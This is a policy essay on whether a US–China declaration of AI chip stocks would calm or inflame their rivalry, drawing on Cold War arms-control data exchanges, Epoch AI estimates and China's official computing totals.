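# Would revealing the US–China compute gap calm or inflame AI rivalry?

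## What a compute declaration is and what stability means

A compute declaration is a government's statement, to another government or to the public, about the artificial intelligence (AI) chips or computing capacity it holds. The idea is modeled on the lists of missiles and bombers that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged during the Cold War. Those two countries had roughly equal long-range nuclear forces, but the United States has several times as much AI computing capacity as China, so exchanging figures would officially show how far behind China is. People who think about arms control disagree on whether that would make the competition calmer or more dangerous.

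Chips attract this attention because governments can count them. They are physical objects, made in a handful of factories and installed in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Companies train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on thousands of chips at once, and they need more chips to serve the model to users. Algorithms and skilled staff matter too, but nobody can inventory them.

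### Counting chips

The chips in question are AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series. Compute is the total calculating capacity of a set of accelerators. Every country owns a mixture of strong and weak chips, so a chip count alone means little. Analysts therefore convert the mixture into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same rated capacity. China's official totals are in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. An H100 is rated at just under 1 PFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic, so one EFLOPS at that precision is about a thousand H100s.

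A hypothetical stock of 200,000 accelerators might contain 50,000 H100s, 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 100,000 of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The 910C has about 0.8 of an H100's rated capacity and the H20 about 0.15. The stock's total capacity is then 50,000 + 40,000 + 15,000 = 105,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), or a little over 100 EFLOPS. The owner could truthfully announce either 200,000 chips or 105,000 H100e, depending on whether it wanted the stock to look larger or smaller.

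The conversion has two weaknesses, so the two governments would have to agree on a unit before comparing their totals. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and its rate at ordinary 32-bit precision is only about a fifteenth of the 16-bit rate. A total in EFLOPS that doesn't state the precision could therefore mislead by a factor of ten or more. The rating also measures only arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers data faster than the H100's, and memory is often the bottleneck when a model answers users' questions, so for that work the H20 is worth much more than 0.15 of an H100.

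### What a declaration could contain

A government could declare only a national total, or it could also list the sites where the chips are, break the stock down by type, or name the owners. A total would tell a rival little beyond the ratio between the two sides. A list of sites would make the total checkable, because inspectors could visit the listed buildings and satellites could look for unlisted ones, but it would also help a saboteur find targets. Chip types would indicate where the hardware came from, which for China could mean admitting to having Nvidia chips that American export controls forbid. Owners' names would separate military computing from commercial computing, at least on paper.

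Chips are harder to assign to a country than missiles, which belonged to the states that declared them. Private companies own most American accelerators, and Chinese firms use some chips outside China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A declaration would need a rule for which country counts a chip in a third country that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents, and the choice of rule would change the ratio.

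### What the Cold War exchanges were for

In diplomacy, a confidence-building measure is a step, such as a data exchange or a hotline, meant to reduce mistrust between rivals without limiting what they own. The famous Cold War data exchanges don't quite fit this definition because they came with treaties that did impose limits, and the exchanged figures were the starting point for those limits.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, together with a memorandum in which each side declared how many launchers and bombers it had. In the first round of talks, which ended in 1972, the Soviet delegation had supplied no figures for its forces, and the negotiators worked from American ones. In 1979, the United States listed 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, 656 launchers for submarine missiles and 573 heavy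 bombers, or 2,283 in all. The Soviet Union listed 1,398, 950 and 156, or 2,504. The treaty set a ceiling of 2,400 that was to fall to 2,250 in 1981, so anyone could calculate that the Soviet Union would have to give up 254 launchers and bombers and the United States 33. The US Senate never ratified the treaty.

START I, the reduction treaty of 1991, had a similar memorandum with data for September 1990. It listed 2,246 missiles and bombers and 10,563 warheads for the United States, and 2,500 and 10,271 for the Soviet Union. Both sides had to come down to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The warhead totals depended on conventions as artificial as the H100-equivalent. For instance, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

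In both treaties, the two sides' totals for launchers and bombers were within about 11 per cent of each other, so neither public learned from the figures that its country was hopelessly behind.

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), signed in 1987, fits the pattern less well. Under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two sides also exchanged far more intrusive data than under SALT II, including the names and coordinates of bases and diagrams of the sites, and in the summer of 1988 each sent inspectors to the other's bases to check the figures. So rivals can exchange detailed data on unequal forces. But the treaty was about to end this inequality, because both sides had agreed to eliminate this class of weapon, and their long-range forces were roughly balanced.

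A compute declaration on its own would be supported by neither a ceiling nor parity, although some draft AI treaties combine chip declarations with limits. China's attitude to nuclear talks gives some idea of how a weaker party sees such an exchange. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Beijing has long resisted American efforts to draw it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The analogy is loose, since warheads are only for war and accelerators are mostly used to make money, but it suggests that the precedents from the 1970s and 1980s cannot simply be applied to a lopsided rivalry.

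### Race stability, crisis stability and accident risk

Whether a disclosure is "stabilising" depends on what it is supposed to stabilise. Race stability means that neither side gains by speeding up its build-up in response to the other. Crisis stability means that neither gains by striking or sabotaging first. Accident risk is the chance that developers who cut corners on safety cause a disaster that harms both sides. This risk has no real counterpart in the treaties above, which dealt with weapons whose effects their makers understood fairly well.

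A missile example shows the difference between race stability and crisis stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker would use up its entire force destroying half of the enemy's, so it has little reason to strike first. If every missile carries ten, as the largest Soviet type did, 200 missiles can destroy all 1,000 enemy silos and leave the attacker with 800. The two forces are equal in either case, so neither government has a reason to build more to catch up. But with ten warheads per missile, both have a strong reason to strike first if war looks likely. An exchange of launcher totals would have looked equally reassuring in both cases, which is one reason the SALT II memorandum counted missiles with multiple warheads separately.

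The reverse also happens. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, gave their leaders a better chance of clearing up a misunderstanding before either side fired. It did not slow missile production, and the Soviet arsenal grew very quickly over the following years.

China might declare a national chip total lower than American planners had feared, along with the locations of its largest data centres. The planners might then decide that they can build more slowly, which would improve race stability. But disclosing the locations would weaken crisis stability if anyone in Washington had been considering sabotage. Accident risk could rise or fall. A developer with a comfortable lead has time for another month of testing before it releases a model, but one that discovers how far behind it is may decide to skip it. Calling the declaration simply "calming"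 or "inflaming" would hide most of these effects.

Subject to that caution, the case for disclosure is that a government that does not know its rival's strength plans against an estimate near the top of the plausible range. When the truth is lower, a believable declaration removes the reason for part of the build-up without requiring either side to give up any chips. The leading state learns that it has room to be more cautious. The trailing state reveals a weakness that was hardly secret, and in return it faces a less frightened opponent.

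Opponents of disclosure argue that fear of the unknown is only one motive for racing. An official figure showing that a rival has several times as much compute turns a vague disadvantage into a national humiliation, and gives every chipmaker and ministry in the trailing state an argument for a crash programme or for smuggling. The leading state may conclude that its pressure is working and apply more. If the trailing state's leaders come to believe that the gap will only widen, they have a reason to take preventive action, meaning force, sabotage or coercion, before the balance gets worse.

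Both positions could be right about the same declaration, because the case for calm rests mostly on how the leading state would behave and the case against rests mostly on how the trailing state would.

### Where diplomacy stood at the end of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the first standing arrangements on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a communication channel for incidents. The fact sheet does not define an incident. In talks before the summit, the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

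*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements together, and they differ in wording. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using a term that Trump prefers, while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue". Washington also promised the next exchange "by" November, and Beijing "in" November. These differences did no harm, but the two governments would have to be much more precise to agree on units and counting rules for chips.

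Both governments also set limits on cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China's foreign ministry said it would keep talking to Washington but that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

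That last detail comes from *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which mainly covers a speech that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on November 10. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent said the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This agenda addresses accident risk and crisis stability, but not race stability, which a compute declaration would affect most directly.

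The Shenzhen meeting took place on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18–19, and lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its most concrete result on AI is known only from Bessent. After returning to Washington, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer: Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of the military. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed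 to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The readout also does not record a November session of the new dialogue.

Compute and chip stocks do not appear in that readout or in the AI provisions of the two governments' September statements. Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, but Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, found little in it beyond United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the reach of international courts and a repeat of the 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war.

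Chips came up around the summit as something to withhold. The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions three days before the two presidents met. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, was still the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese customers were ordering few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips, in which it was "probably many years behind". American officials already describe China's weakness in public, but in a declaration China itself would state the figure.

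The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and they expected to meet again in Miami in December. In nuclear policy that phrase usually means arms-race and crisis stability, but Beijing uses it more broadly. Wang (2026), in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained it as respect, fairness and reciprocity, with fairness including "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages". An exchange of compute figures in 2026 would document an advantage of that kind.

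## How large the US lead is and how much of it is already public

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, by the best public estimates. The ratio comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Neither government issued it, though China's publishes a national total several times a year. The US government publishes no such total, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data when they charted computing capacity. They cautioned that the Chinese figures were a lower bound because they covered only verified systems.

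### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI combined customs records with estimates of domestic production and found that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Customs records cover most accelerators because few countries make advanced chips, so most cross a border on their way to a data centre. A customs entry typically gives only a value and a broad product category, so converting it into compute takes some guesswork about which chips were in the shipment.

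China's share is lower when the same group counts compute by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The analysts started from chip makers' sales, which they also had to estimate because the makers seldom publish how many units they sell. For Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, they worked backwards from the revenue in earnings reports. They then divided the chips among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending, outside estimates and their own study of large data centres. By their estimate, Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total. All Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the top American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres.

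Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI left out of its ownership figures, probably explain most of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so China's share of just over 5 per cent is a little more than 1 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by then, which would raise China's share to nearly 9 per cent. Trade records can show some of these chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so a smuggler hiding a server from American officials has less reason to hide it from Chinese customs.

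The sources also differ in two smaller ways. For China, the ownership count covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, while the customs-based estimate should also include chips from smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon. A chip that Microsoft runs in Ireland counts as American in the ownership data and as Irish in the location data.

The size of the lead therefore depends on the counting rule, and a negotiator could defend any of the following ratios. By location, the US has 72 per cent and China 10 per cent, or about seven to one. If the same shares held at the end of 2025, the US hosted roughly 14 million H100e and China 2 million. By ownership, the five largest American hyperscalers alone had over 70 per cent, which gives about thirteen to one before counting any other American company. Adding the smuggled chips to the Chinese side lowers that ratio to about eight to one.

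The date of the count matters almost as much, because the stock of chips tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of that year if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. A government that declares all the chips its companies have bought would therefore report far more than one that declares only those in operation.

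Outsiders can also learn a good deal about single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track the construction of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from October 2023, when builders began to clear the land. The analysts count a building as operational when the structure is complete and the cooling-tower fans show the coloured streaks that moving objects leave in such images. In March 2026 they did not count one building because no water vapour was rising from its cooling towers and a crane still stood over it. In May they saw moving fans and cars parked out front, and counted it. They estimate power from the cooling equipment, and compute from the power and the chips Huawei had available. By August three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and about 81,000 H100e of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

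That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. The percentage implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI's figures imply for all of China at the end of 2025. The Horinger number is much less certain than it looks, though. Nobody outside Huawei has counted the servers, and for some buildings the analysts multiplied the reported capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district.

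### China's official totals

Two Chinese agencies publish figures for "intelligent computing", the official term for computing capacity suited to AI. The National Data Administration reported 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, for the end of 2025. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (CCPIT, 2026) says the agency's report also ranked China's capacity second in the world, so the Chinese government has already acknowledged that it trails the US, though not by how much. More recent official figures are also public. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) carried one for March 2026, and *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives the data administration's total for the end of July as 2.45 million PFLOPS.

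The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has its own series of computing power totals. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) reported the June total. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reported the September total, which a ministry official announced at a press conference on October 20.

At the H100's 16-bit rating of about 0.99 PFLOPS, the total for the end of 2025 comes to 1,590,000 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.6 million H100e. If the other totals are at the same precision, they convert as follows:

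| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | CCPIT |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.9 million | CGTN |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | CCTV News |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 million | 高 and 向 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 周 and 赵 |

Epoch AI estimates that China had 660,000 smuggled H100e at the end of 2025, about a third of its compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The official figure for the same date is a fifth lower. The two figures are fairly close given that one comes from Chinese officials and the other from foreign analysts reading indictments and earnings reports, but this could be partly luck. Epoch AI's range for smuggling is so wide that its total for China could be between about 1.5 and 2.8 million, and the official method has several gaps, any of which could change the result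 a lot.

Precision is the biggest of them. At the end of 2024, the industry ministry put the country's intelligent computing at only 90 EFLOPS, in a statement that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) carried. The data administration's total a year later was almost 18 times as high, and nobody builds that fast. The likeliest explanation is a change of unit. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, noted that China's national computing programme was aiming for 300 EFLOPS in 2025 at 32-bit precision, and the Beijing Municipal Government also defined a data centre's computing power at 32 bits, where the same chips have a much lower rating. The officials who gave the March and July totals for 2026 specified 16 bits, but the ministry's June and September announcements mention no precision at all. (The ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers uses a more demanding standard again, as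 the South China Morning Post's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) mentions, so nobody should set its figures beside these.)

Even "16-bit" is ambiguous. Chip makers advertise a "dense" rating, which counts every multiplication, and a "sparse" one, which assumes that the chip can skip half of them because one of the numbers is zero. The sparse rating of an H100 is twice the dense one. None of the announcements specifies which rating the agencies add up. If it is the sparse one, 1,590 EFLOPS is only about 800,000 H100e, and the American lead at the end of 2025 was closer to eighteen to one than to seven to one. The rough agreement with Epoch AI's estimate suggests, but does not prove, that the agencies use dense ratings.

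Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent slightly differently, using dense 8-bit operations. This probably matters little, because most modern accelerators gain as much from the switch to 8 bits as the H100 does.

It's also unclear which chips the agencies count and whether those chips are in use. The Beijing Municipal Government's definition has a high-performance computing category that covers graphics and physical simulation as well as AI, so a national total on that basis would include chips that nobody uses to train models. CCTV News reported that 71.4 per cent of the racks in China's computing facilities were in use in June. If the June total of 2,185 EFLOPS measures what those facilities could hold when full, the installed chips might provide about 1,560 EFLOPS.

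The central government may not have a complete view either. It runs a platform that monitors computing facilities and directs work to them. CGTN reported that in March the platform covered 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or about 72 per cent. By July, 高 and 向 reported, the share had fallen to 59 per cent, or 1.45 million out of 2.45 million. Officials presumably learn about the rest from reports by companies and provinces, and provinces that compete for investment have a motive to overstate their capacity.

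The two agencies' figures don't quite match. Linear interpolation between the ministry's June and September totals gives about 2,320 EFLOPS at the end of July, 5 per cent below the data administration's number. The mismatch in late 2025 is harder to explain. The ministry said that September's 2,592 EFLOPS was 146 per cent more than a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. Capacity would have had to grow by half in one quarter to reach the data administration's 1,590 by December, and it has grown by less than a fifth in every quarter since. Either an unusually large number of data centres opened that autumn or the agencies were counting different things.

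If the 146 per cent growth figure is accurate, China's stock multiplied by about 2.5 in a year. World capacity multiplied by 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so China roughly held its share. But the absolute gap between the US and China is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips, while China's official total rose by about 410,000.

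### What a declaration would add

Anyone can already look up China's official total, a respectable estimate of the American one, and satellite pictures of individual data centres. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China has also published its target for 2030. A declaration of only the two national totals would therefore add little. An official American total would be new, but it would surprise few people, because the companies that own most of the chips report their spending to shareholders and some disclose more. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI worked out that the company was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips.

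Verification would be worth much more. No outsider can currently check the Chinese total, and the margin of error from numerical precision and sparsity alone is larger than anything the two governments are likely to argue about. Disclosing how the total was calculated would remove much of the uncertainty without inspections. Inspections would deal with the rest, such as whether racks are empty.

It is unclear who owns the chips, especially in China. Epoch AI breaks down American ownership by company but puts all Chinese buyers in one category, so one cannot tell from the public figures whether China's compute is concentrated in a few firms that could train a leading model or scattered among hundreds of local government projects. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most leading AI developers rent the chips they use, so a useful declaration would name the main users as well as the owners.

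The location of China's computing capacity is partly public. Chinese officials say eight regional hubs and three other designated zones hold over 85 per cent of capacity. In November, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) put the number of facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips at 52, the same as in June. Neither announcement lists the facilities, so Epoch AI had to find Horinger and its buildings one by one.

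None of these sources separates military from civilian computing for either country. A defence ministry would want this information most, but it is also the hardest to declare honestly, because the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and plan air strikes on the same day. The governments could list the chips their armed forces own, but other countries could learn little from that list about how much computing those forces could requisition or rent.

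Epoch AI's Chinese ownership figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as would a total of capacity on Chinese soil. American rules generally allow these rentals, with restrictions on certain users and uses. If a Chinese company rented 200,000 H100e in Malaysia, the compute available to China would grow by about a tenth, based on Epoch AI's total for 2025, but the national stock would not change. American cloud companies know who many of these customers are, so Washington may be able to learn more about this part of China's compute from them than from a Chinese declaration.

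### From compute to capability

A government would want to know its rival's chip count mainly to judge what the rival's AI can do. For that purpose, it helps to convert the compute gap into time. Developers keep finding better methods, so each year they need less compute to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this gain is about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 600 units of compute to train today would take 100 units a year from now.

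Suppose the trailing state has one-seventh of the leading state's compute and uses equally good methods. It can match the leading state's current model once better methods have cut the compute needed to a seventh. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year and *t* is the wait in years, then 6^*t* = 7, so *t* = ln 7 / ln 6 ≈ 1.09, or about 13 months. At the thirteen-to-one ratio from the ownership data, the wait is 17 months.

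This calculation assumes that the trailing state's stock of compute stays fixed, but China's is growing. If it also grows by 2.5 times a year, what China can train grows by 6 × 2.5 = 15 times a year, and the wait falls to ln 7 / ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years, a little under nine months. The leading state will have advanced by then, so matching its current model would not mean catching up.

The observed lag is shorter than either figure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. A three-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 6^0.25, or only about 1.6 to one, so something other than chips must be making up the difference.

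A single training run needs less compute than one might expect from the national totals. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, a realistic rate for training. A site with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, such as Horinger, could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days.

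Huawei's chips would probably need longer in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. But even if the run took three times as long, China would still have many times the number of chips needed.

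Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because researchers use a lot of compute before the final run on experiments to find out which methods work. A rival that learns the results can skip most of the experiments. Rivals can learn some of them from published papers and downloadable models, and engineers take more of this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some methods are hard to keep secret for long, since knowing that a competitor has made something work is a strong hint about where to look.

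Distillation is a more direct shortcut. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It pays mostly for the questions and a comparatively cheap round of training, rather than for the experiments, failed runs and human feedback that made the stronger model's answers good. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

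In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Kimi's developer Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts fit their side's interests, since Washington wants tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work. Distillation works only on models that the copier can query, so it can help a company catch up but is a poor way to take the lead. An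 American company could prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping that model to itself.

How each country allocates its compute also matters. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers, all American, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to tasks such as choosing which advertisements to show. Moonshot's competitors therefore have perhaps 1 or 2 million H100e each, rather than the 14 million in the United States as a whole. Even so, OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million was slightly more than the official total for all of China. Chinese compute is also split among many uses, so without figures for individual Chinese developers, we can't tell whether the gap between companies is narrower or wider than the gap between countries.

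The 13-month and three-month lags also measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show whether compute matters. The 13-month figure estimates the gap between what the two sides could train if they used the same methods and put the same share of their chips into the job. The three-month figure comes from Raschka's comparison of benchmark scores for released models. The leading American developers have stronger models that they have not released, which makes the true lag longer. The lag also depends on the type of test. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap in cybersecurity about twice as long as the one Raschka found overall. A model's nationality is an even poorer guide to its developer's position, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the closed models by about six months despite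 Amazon's huge stock of chips.

Benchmarks measure how well one copy of a model performs, not how many copies its owner can run. A country with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model to write software, search for weaknesses in a rival's networks or do AI research. The gap in this kind of work may be wider than seven to one. In Epoch AI's data, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year when rated compute grew 2.6 times. Agent capacity grew faster because the newest chips have improved in memory and in communication between chips as well as in arithmetic. China cannot legally buy most of those chips, although the fast memory of its H20s partly offsets this disadvantage.

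The US also leads in AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of the gap comes from lower prices and from open-weight models, which anyone can run without paying the developer. But the gap is the size one would expect from the chip count, even though the companies' best models are only months apart.

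## How disclosure could calm worst-case estimates

Compute declarations could calm the rivalry because governments tend to plan against a high estimate of their rival's capabilities. That estimate influences how strict a government makes its export controls, how hard it pushes its own developers and how much safety testing it requires. The standard example of this habit is the American fear of Soviet missiles at the end of the 1950s.

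### From a range of beliefs to a plan

A planner in Washington might think that China has between 1 and 6 million H100e, with every figure in that range equally likely. The average is 3.5 million, but it is a poor basis for a plan because the United States could lose its lead in a technology with military uses if it underestimates China's compute, but would only waste money and effort if it overestimates it.

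Shops that order stock before they know the demand have the same problem, and the planner can use the same solution to decide how far above the average to go. Let *s* be the loss from underestimating the rival by one unit and *e* the loss from overestimating it by one unit. Raising the planning figure by a unit avoids a loss of *s* if the rival turns out to be stronger than the figure and adds a loss of *e* if it turns out to be weaker. The planner should keep raising the figure until the probability that the rival is weaker reaches *s* / (*s* + *e*). If underestimating is nine times as harmful as overestimating, this probability is 0.9, so the planner uses the 90th percentile, which in this example is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 million.

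China then declares 2.5 million H100e, and inspectors confirm it. The planning figure falls by 3 million, or 55 per cent, although the average estimate was only 1 million too high. The other 2 million was a margin the planner had added for uncertainty. Even a declaration of 3.5 million, the planner's average estimate, would have made that margin unnecessary.

A planner in Beijing thinks the United States has between 10 and 20 million H100e and uses the same percentile, which gives a planning figure of 19 million. If the United States declares 18 million, that figure falls by only 5 per cent.

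This contrast depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the American total had turned out to be 12 million, the Chinese planner's figure would have fallen by 37 per cent. The two governments also differ in what they could do with the news, and that difference depends less on the numbers. Suppose Washington wants four times as much compute as China, and Beijing wants half as much as the United States.

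| Millions of H100e | Planner in Washington | Planner in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Believed range of the rival's stock | 1–6 | 10–20 |
| Planning figure before disclosure | 5.5 | 19 |
| Verified figure | 2.5 | 18 |
| Own stock | 18 | 2.5 |
| Own stock wanted before disclosure | 22 | 9.5 |
| Own stock wanted after disclosure | 10 | 9 |

Before the exchange, the United States thinks it is 4 million H100e short of what it wants. Afterwards, it learns it has 8 million more than it wants. China's shortfall falls only from 7 million to 6.5 million, so it keeps building as before. Even if the US total had been 10 million, the bottom of the range, China would still have had to double its stock. Disclosure across a wide gap therefore reassures mainly the leading state. The trailing state already knows it is behind, and no plausible figure for its rival's stock would let it stop building.

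The effect on Washington would probably be smaller than in the example, because the public estimates are already narrower than 1 to 6 million. Smuggled chips are the largest source of doubt. In June, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, gave the Senate banking committee a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e around the central estimate of 660,000. A cautious planner who uses the top of that range adds 940,000 H100e to the central estimate, or more than eleven data centres like Huawei's at Horinger. For China's whole stock, the top of the range implied by Epoch AI's figures is 2.8 million. If the planner had assumed that number and learned that the truth was 2 million, the planning figure would fall by 29 per cent. The effect could be larger for an official who suspects a secret state programme that the public estimates miss, and smaller for one who already has good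 intelligence on China's stock.

The relief from a single declaration would also fade within a year, leaving the planner guessing again. China's official total grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, and at that rate a stock of 2.5 million H100e would reach 5.5 million in ten months. The two governments would therefore have to repeat the declaration, perhaps every quarter.

Planners also have to guess how many chips the rival will make. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, McGuire deliberately made a very high estimate of Huawei's production. He assumed 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were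 improving so quickly. An official who accepts this analysis already has little reason to fear Chinese chip production, so a declaration about it would add little reassurance.

The mechanism may be weakest at the step from planning to purchasing. In the Cold War, the officials who worried about Soviet missiles also ordered the American ones. Most American accelerators, however, belong to companies that buy them because customers pay for computing. Google would be unlikely to cancel an order because a planner in Washington had lowered an estimate of China's stock. A reassuring figure could affect what the government controls, such as export rules, safety requirements and any decision to slow development, but it would have much less effect on how fast the United States adds chips.

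### Would anyone believe a low figure?

China's official total computing power for March 2026 was 1,882 EFLOPS, close to what foreign analysts would have guessed. But in April the South China Morning Post reported the figure as a sign of a possible "dark pool" of computing power, because it was more than 6,000 times China's total on the Top500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

Part of the factor of 6,000 comes from the units. On the Top500's stricter standard, according to the same article, the Chinese total would be only about 120 to 230 EFLOPS, which accounts for a factor of 8 to 16. Most of the rest arises because the ranking covers only machines that their owners enter. One of its founders, Jack Dongarra, told the newspaper in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines, and few commercial AI data centres take part in any country. The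 same kind of comparison would give the United States a dark pool too, since the American stock of about 14 million H100e comes to some 14,000 EFLOPS, while El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the list, is rated at 1.8 EFLOPS.

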